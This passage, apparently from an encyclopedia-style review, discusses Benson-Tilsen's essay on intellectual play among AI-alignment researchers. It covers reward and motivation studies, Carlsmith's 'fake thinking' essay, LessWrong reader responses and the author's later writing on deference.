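Research on rewards is more extensive and more disputed. In a typical experiment, researchers give people an enjoyable task, such as a puzzle, and reward some of them for doing it. They then leave everyone alone and see who carries on. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part reduced how much people chose to do the task afterwards by 0.40 standard deviations, which means that about 66% of unrewarded people would do more of it than the average rewarded person. Rewards for finishing reduced it by 0.36, and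 rewards for doing well by 0.28. Rewards had a smaller effect on how interesting people rated the task, lowering ratings by 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Positive feedback increased both measures by about 0.3, and tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students.

Cameron and Pierce (1994) had concluded that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied with another analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. But they also found harm when people already liked the task and researchers promised them a tangible reward that depended only loosely on how well they did. The two sides mainly disagree about how common the harm is.

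These experiments tested rewards rather than reasons, so they apply only indirectly to the newcomer, who isn't being paid to think about octopuses. The results on feedback may be more relevant. If praise increases interest, people who get excited only about plans to stop AGI could help by getting excited about the octopus too.

### Lying or abstaining

Benson-Tilsen also directly criticizes the demand that people justify everything they do by its consequences. Under that demand, someone who wants to do something for another reason must lie about its consequences or not do it, and Benson-Tilsen considers both options bad.

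A third option is to justify a general policy. A newcomer could tell a supervisor, "I'm keeping Friday afternoons for whatever interests me. I expect it to make me a better researcher, and I won't be reporting on it." If the newcomer believes this, they are being honest, and they don't need to justify any particular Friday. So Benson-Tilsen's argument works against demanding a reason for each act, but a supervisor can still ask for a reason for the policy.

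But the newcomer can face the same choice again when they have to defend the policy. Someone who expects AGI within a year may honestly estimate that free Fridays will take away more work than they add. If they still want their Fridays, they have to give them up or exaggerate the benefits.

Another option, proposed by a commenter on LessWrong, is to say that an activity is fun, which is good in itself, and then add Benson-Tilsen's whole article as a further justification. Benson-Tilsen liked the part about fun, which he thought was "barely trying to be a justification" because it just relies on an ordinary sense of what is good. He was wary of adding the article because, he replied, trying to justify unjustified play implies that it needs justifying.

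Giving reasons for play doesn't logically imply that play needs them. A doctor who says that friendship is good for the heart doesn't imply that people need a medical reason to have friends. If Benson-Tilsen were right, his own list would also undermine what it defends. His claim is more plausible if he means that the habit of justifying play is bad for it. A person who recites the benefits every time they pick up a puzzle may come to feel that they have to, and Fishbach and Choi's results suggest that they might put the puzzle down sooner.

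Calling fun good in itself also answers the dilemma, because enjoyment is one of the consequences of what a person does, and they can mention it without lying. But it won't count for much with anyone who weighs it against human extinction. *Have faux evil EA energy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a comic way to avoid doing that calculation on the spot. Instead of being angry with themselves while they enjoy something, people can cackle like a villain who has pulled off a heist of pleasure, and decide later whether to do it again.

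### Carlsmith's fake and real thinking

Almost two years after Benson-Tilsen's essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in *Fake thinking and real thinking* (2025), also with AI risk as a main example. He does not name Benson-Tilsen or the essay in the text, acknowledgements or footnotes. But both men write for much the same community, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that they noticed the same thing independently.

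Carlsmith describes a spectrum from fake to real thinking with five aspects. A person's thinking is more real when it looks past their concepts to the world, uses concepts they actually believe in, works something out afresh, tries to find the truth rather than defend a position, and affects them emotionally to some degree. His example of not working things out afresh is rehearsing ideas he has already had or picked up from others in the AI world, which Benson-Tilsen would also call fake. Carlsmith considers curiosity perhaps the clearest case of real thinking, and when a conversation goes flat, he slows down and asks himself what feels most alive.

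But Carlsmith wants people to keep in mind why they are thinking about something. If someone asks whether there is any water in the fridge, it doesn't help to say that there is water in the aubergine's cells. He also says real thinking takes effort, which is worth making roughly in proportion to the stakes and the difficulty of the subject. By that standard, thinking about the octopus deserves very little effort. Benson-Tilsen separates urgent real thinking from play, but Carlsmith puts both in one category because he cares about how well thinking makes contact with the world and much less about what prompted it.

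One reader of Carlsmith's essay couldn't relate to believing that one is making progress when one isn't. This reader compared their ability to notice confusion to their ability to taste exactly how much alcohol is in a cocktail. People like that may not need either essay's warning about fake thinking, though they could still neglect play.

In *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, John Wentworth (2025) suggests that if Carlsmith has found a single distinction, it is between thoughts about the physical world and thoughts about other worlds. By that distinction, a mathematician absorbed in circles on an imaginary cylinder might be doing fictional thinking, however carefully they worked. The mathematician does better on Carlsmith's own five aspects, because they are working out something new and have no position to defend.

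Carlsmith also uses "play" in nearly the opposite sense. He calls fake thinking "playing at thinking" and borrows C. S. Lewis's image of children playing at burglars who suddenly go quiet because they may have heard a real footstep in the hall. He then imagines children who hear the footsteps and make them part of the game. Carlsmith means pretending, whereas Benson-Tilsen means exploring, and people can find it hard to tell which of the two they are doing. Someone might happily spend many evenings inventing ways for AI to end the world, using ideas they don't really believe and never looking for anything that could prove them wrong. That person is following their own interest and needs no justification, so Benson-Tilsen's description of playful thinking seems to fit, and he has no name for fake play as he does for fake urgent thinking.

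## How did readers respond, and what did the author answer?

The essay was popular on LessWrong, among the people it criticizes. By June 2026 it had 393 points and 49 comments there, and only twelve posts from 2023 had scored higher. The copy that Benson-Tilsen posted on the Effective Altruism Forum had 62 points and two comments by February 2026.

LessWrong also holds a yearly vote on which older posts have lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, people wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them, and 408 people voted. The essay came seventh, one place below Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development. Strohl's essay on burnout came 58th. The site gives more weight to votes from members with higher standing, typically multiplying them by 8 or 9 for long-standing members and by 14 for a few.

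These figures measure approval within one community, and the voters had no more data than Benson-Tilsen on whether play improves research. People may also like an essay because it gives them permission to do something they enjoy. But the result fits Tsvi's guess in the dialogue that most people in the circle would agree with him if asked.

A LessWrong team member who featured the essay gave a reason why people might agree with it and still not play. A decade earlier, when it was easy to think that AGI was 30 to 60 years away, there was more time for play. Now, the team member wrote, many people work on AI risk full-time, and "we're almost colluding in creating a culture that doesn't allow time for play". The team member missed the posts that came from raw interest, such as one explaining that trees are not a single branch of the evolutionary tree. Because this person helps decide which posts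 the site promotes, the comment supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that the community sends a message nobody states. However, a shorter time to AGI also weakens the case for play as an investment, as the break-even calculation shows, and the team member didn't address that.

### Duty and good ideas

Several readers said that the essay described their own lives. One was an alignment researcher who had contributed to "Cyborgism", a proposal for using language models to extend human thinking. This researcher had spent most of the previous two years on "duty" and had seen it wear down their productivity and judgement. Before that, they had followed whatever was fun for about six months, and they credited what they did for fun with most of their usefulness to the field. Those six months began right after they learned of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and decided to devote their life to alignment,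 so taking on an urgent cause doesn't always stop people playing, at least at first.

Another reader said their best ideas had come when they felt unusually little guilt or obligation. They suggested that people who try to maximize their impact learn to ask within seconds whether an idea is impactful, and nearly always answer "probably not". But even very useful ideas look unpromising at first and may need days of refinement, and days without impact feel terrible to such people. Benson-Tilsen makes this point more briefly in his list of justifications, where he says that many important ideas are still provisional and that play helps to nurture them.

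A third reader had been intensely curious from age 11 to 14, learning to program, taking online courses on special relativity and songwriting, and experimenting on ants. Then they began to feel that all their learning had to serve a goal. They worked through mathematics topics from a checklist, partly to have achievements they could talk about, and avoided puzzles they might fail at. Later they tried to force themselves to think playfully, which made things worse. Nothing in this account involves AI, so the problem may be common among ambitious young people generally.

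These readers all chose to comment, and they described their own pasts from memory. Even if they remember accurately, causation could run the other way, because someone whose work is going well probably feels less guilty and has more energy for play. Researchers who had done good work out of duty had little reason to reply. One reader did say they were curious about useful topics but not useless ones, and preferred it that way.

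The one review written for the yearly vote makes a more specific claim, that intellectual play counteracts political bias. The reviewer finds that for a brief period after switching from play to a politically charged topic, they can think about the topic itself with less interference. Nguyen's argument doesn't explain this, because he expects people to benefit from trying on other perspectives, whereas the reviewer seems to benefit from having just played with something else. An experimenter could test the claim fairly easily by letting half of a group play with an idea before everyone assesses a political argument.

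A few readers took up questions from the appendix. Benson-Tilsen had asked how the hollow body of a guitar could make a string louder, when the energy leaving the string was presumably turning into sound already. One reader answered that the surroundings affect how fast the string loses energy, so with the chamber behind it the string emits more sound each second and dies away sooner. Benson-Tilsen asked why strings on a bare fretboard wouldn't then be the loudest. The reader compared the air beside the string to a cashier, since the same cashier takes in more money at some shops than at others. Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't get it yet and probably wasn't giving it enough attention.

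### Bicycles and mud balls

One reader liked the essay but didn't recognize the kind of fun it describes. As a child they had ridden bicycles without wondering how the gears worked, played Pokémon without much strategy, and made *dorodango* (shiny balls of mud) without asking why some kinds of mud shine better. They learned the essay's kind of fun in their early teens, because they had read in Feynman's books and Yudkowsky's essays that this is what smart people do. In the essay's dialogue, however, Tsvi assures the newcomer that they definitely had this kind of fun as a child.

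A user called cherrvak agreed, and found it "awfully convenient" that all the fun in the essay involved physics and mathematics. Cherrvak said that most people, even very technical ones, would rather dance, draw or play sport, and worried that readers would conclude there is a proper way for clever people to have fun. The criticism is unfair to the dialogue, which also covers the octopus and the origin of writing, but it is true of the appendix. There, Benson-Tilsen turns even a mandala on the grass beside a street in Oakland into an algebra problem. Its rings repeat 16, 8, 28, 24, 32 and 12 times around the centre. The largest number that divides all of these is 4, so the whole pattern looks the same after a quarter turn. Benson-Tilsen then asks whether other collections of symmetries always have a largest one in common.

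Benson-Tilsen answered that his subject was playful thinking rather than fun in general, and that he had probably caused the confusion by using the word "fun" too loosely. He told the first reader that fun is broader and deeper than playful thinking. He added that playful thinking can be serious, and can include a mentor's harsh feedback or a way of thinking learned from somebody else. He described two people in his reply to cherrvak. The first decides against a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is too urgent, which Benson-Tilsen said might worry him a bit but seemed sane. The second stops thinking about things they are really curious about because they can't see how it helps alignment, and he said he would want to know who told them that was a good idea.

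If playful thinking can be taught, it doesn't matter much that some people learned it from books. But the essay's practical advice is mostly to stop interfering with the mind, which assumes that the mind already knows what to do. Without the pressure, the reader with the mud balls might just go back to bicycles.

cherrvak still thought the essay needed examples from outside mathematics, and offered two: why drawings of beautiful faces often have so little detail, and why some of the Beatles' love songs have sinister undertones. cherrvak invited Benson-Tilsen to explain how either could apply to alignment. He thought the first might lead somewhere, because people's experience is the best data available about real minds. Another commenter managed both, proposing that one ask whether the songs were "aligned with the desires of the audience". The commenter was only taking up cherrvak's invitation,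 but it is funny to see how quickly the Beatles became an alignment problem.

### Alice and Bob

Another reader objected that the phrase "throw your mind away" is hyperbole, and didn't want such hyperbole to become routine on LessWrong. This reader said that people who do nothing out of curiosity may limit their minds but still have them. The complaint is fair by the essay's own definitions. Benson-Tilsen counts urgent real thinking as thinking, so someone who did only that would still be using their mind.

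A more sympathetic reader had spent more time on mathematics unrelated to their job since reading the essay. This reader said that some people do urgent, real thinking well and can reasonably choose to play less. Benson-Tilsen replied, "Definitely," and said he hoped to make more room for those people too.

He explained this with a story. Alice wants to work intensely on something urgent, and does. Bob sees her and feels pressure to do the same, but when he tries, he throws his mind away. He can tell that the pressure hurts him and comes partly from Alice, but he doesn't understand why it hurts and has no argument for openly refusing. So he quietly pressures Alice to be less intense. If Bob could better defend what matters to him, he would have less reason to pressure her, and she could work as hard as she liked.

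The story suggests that helping Bob withstand the pressure, instead of asking Alice to hide her enthusiasm, would partly answer the essay's open question about coordination. Benson-Tilsen calls the story "fairly theoretical", though he says it would explain some of his experiences. This approach works best if Alice and Bob have separate projects. If Alice needs Bob's help to meet a deadline, she still has a reason to press him, even if he is self-confident.

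### The tyranny of whys

One reader disliked the essay at first, then returned to it a year or two later and found that it described something they had lost and were trying to relearn. They thought they had missed the point because the essay seemed to present naive deference as the cause, which wasn't how they or most people they knew had got into trouble. Their own problem was what they called "instrumentalization", or the "tyranny of whys". A person can fall into it alone, by caring deeply and somewhat neurotically about a goal. Such a person asks almost instantly whether each new idea is useful for the goal. Most ideas fail, and the person trims and twists the rest until they fit the goal and feel like obligations.

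This confused Benson-Tilsen, who pointed out that most of the dialogue is about making everything serve a goal and that it discusses deference mainly in one paragraph. The reader accepted this and said they had been trying to explain their own reaction. Benson-Tilsen is right about the text, but the disagreement affects what people should do. He asks readers not to hint to others that their interests are a waste of energy. That would help a newcomer who takes cues from the group, but not someone who would ask "is this useful?" even alone on an island. The reader who judged ideas by their impact within seconds had much the same private habit.

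Deference can also damage curiosity, as Benson-Tilsen had explained in *Dangers of deference*, written in September 2022. If people are going to defer anyway, new information makes little difference to what they will believe or do. He thinks their brains "can kind of tell that", so they seek less information. He adds that people who defer also copy beliefs they wrongly read into a leader's behaviour, much as a newcomer learns from other people's excitement that only plans to stop AGI count. The two explanations are compatible, because someone can ask whether each idea is useful and let the group decide what "useful" means.

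### Second thoughts about deference

Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in November 2025 in *The problem of graceful deference*. He recalls that around 2016 he would have explained his work on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) by giving a chain of reasons leading from it to the design of safe AI. He still thinks those reasons are true, but he wishes he had admitted that he was mostly following Yudkowsky's lead, on a topic that appealed to him and suited his mathematical training.

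This complicates the essay's claim that a sense of fun leads people to think what others aren't thinking. Benson-Tilsen found decision theory interesting, but he still ended up on the subject the most influential person around him had chosen. He suspects that deference to Yudkowsky led the whole group to put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. In the comments, Wei Dai, another longtime writer on decision theory, asked why Benson-Tilsen and others hadn't just chosen not to defer. Benson-Tilsen replied that nobody can avoid deferring altogether, and people can only choose which questions to investigate for themselves and in what order.

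He therefore wants people to say openly when they are deferring. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he lists the loss of "powerful intrinsic motivation" among the dangers of deference. He also recalls that many of the newcomers he mentored in several programmes went around workshops asking established experts, including him, what they should work on. He tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus", but never really worked out how. His experience supports the essay's picture of newcomers, though it is one mentor's recollection. His difficulty also gives some reason to doubt that warning people about deference does much to stop it.

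Later that month, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he told researchers to defer as little as possible and to dwell on fundamental questions for as long as it takes. He also warned them against needless sacrifice, because people who grit their teeth for a good cause could often have been happier and more productive otherwise. He didn't discuss play, but he did tell readers to test their ideas, which he had not done in the 2023 essay. He recommended that they find the fatal flaws in five proposals for safe AGI, then invent one or two of their own and find the flaws in those too, and do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. Under the 2023 essay's definitions, this is urgent real thinking, because the aim of understanding alignment directs all of it.

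By then he was no longer encouraging people to work on the problem. He thought stopping research that makes AI more capable was more important, and he considered raising human intelligence a better investment than alignment research. He hoped that people who felt such research demanded too much of them would say so, instead of taking a loosely related job and convincing themselves that they were working on the hard part.
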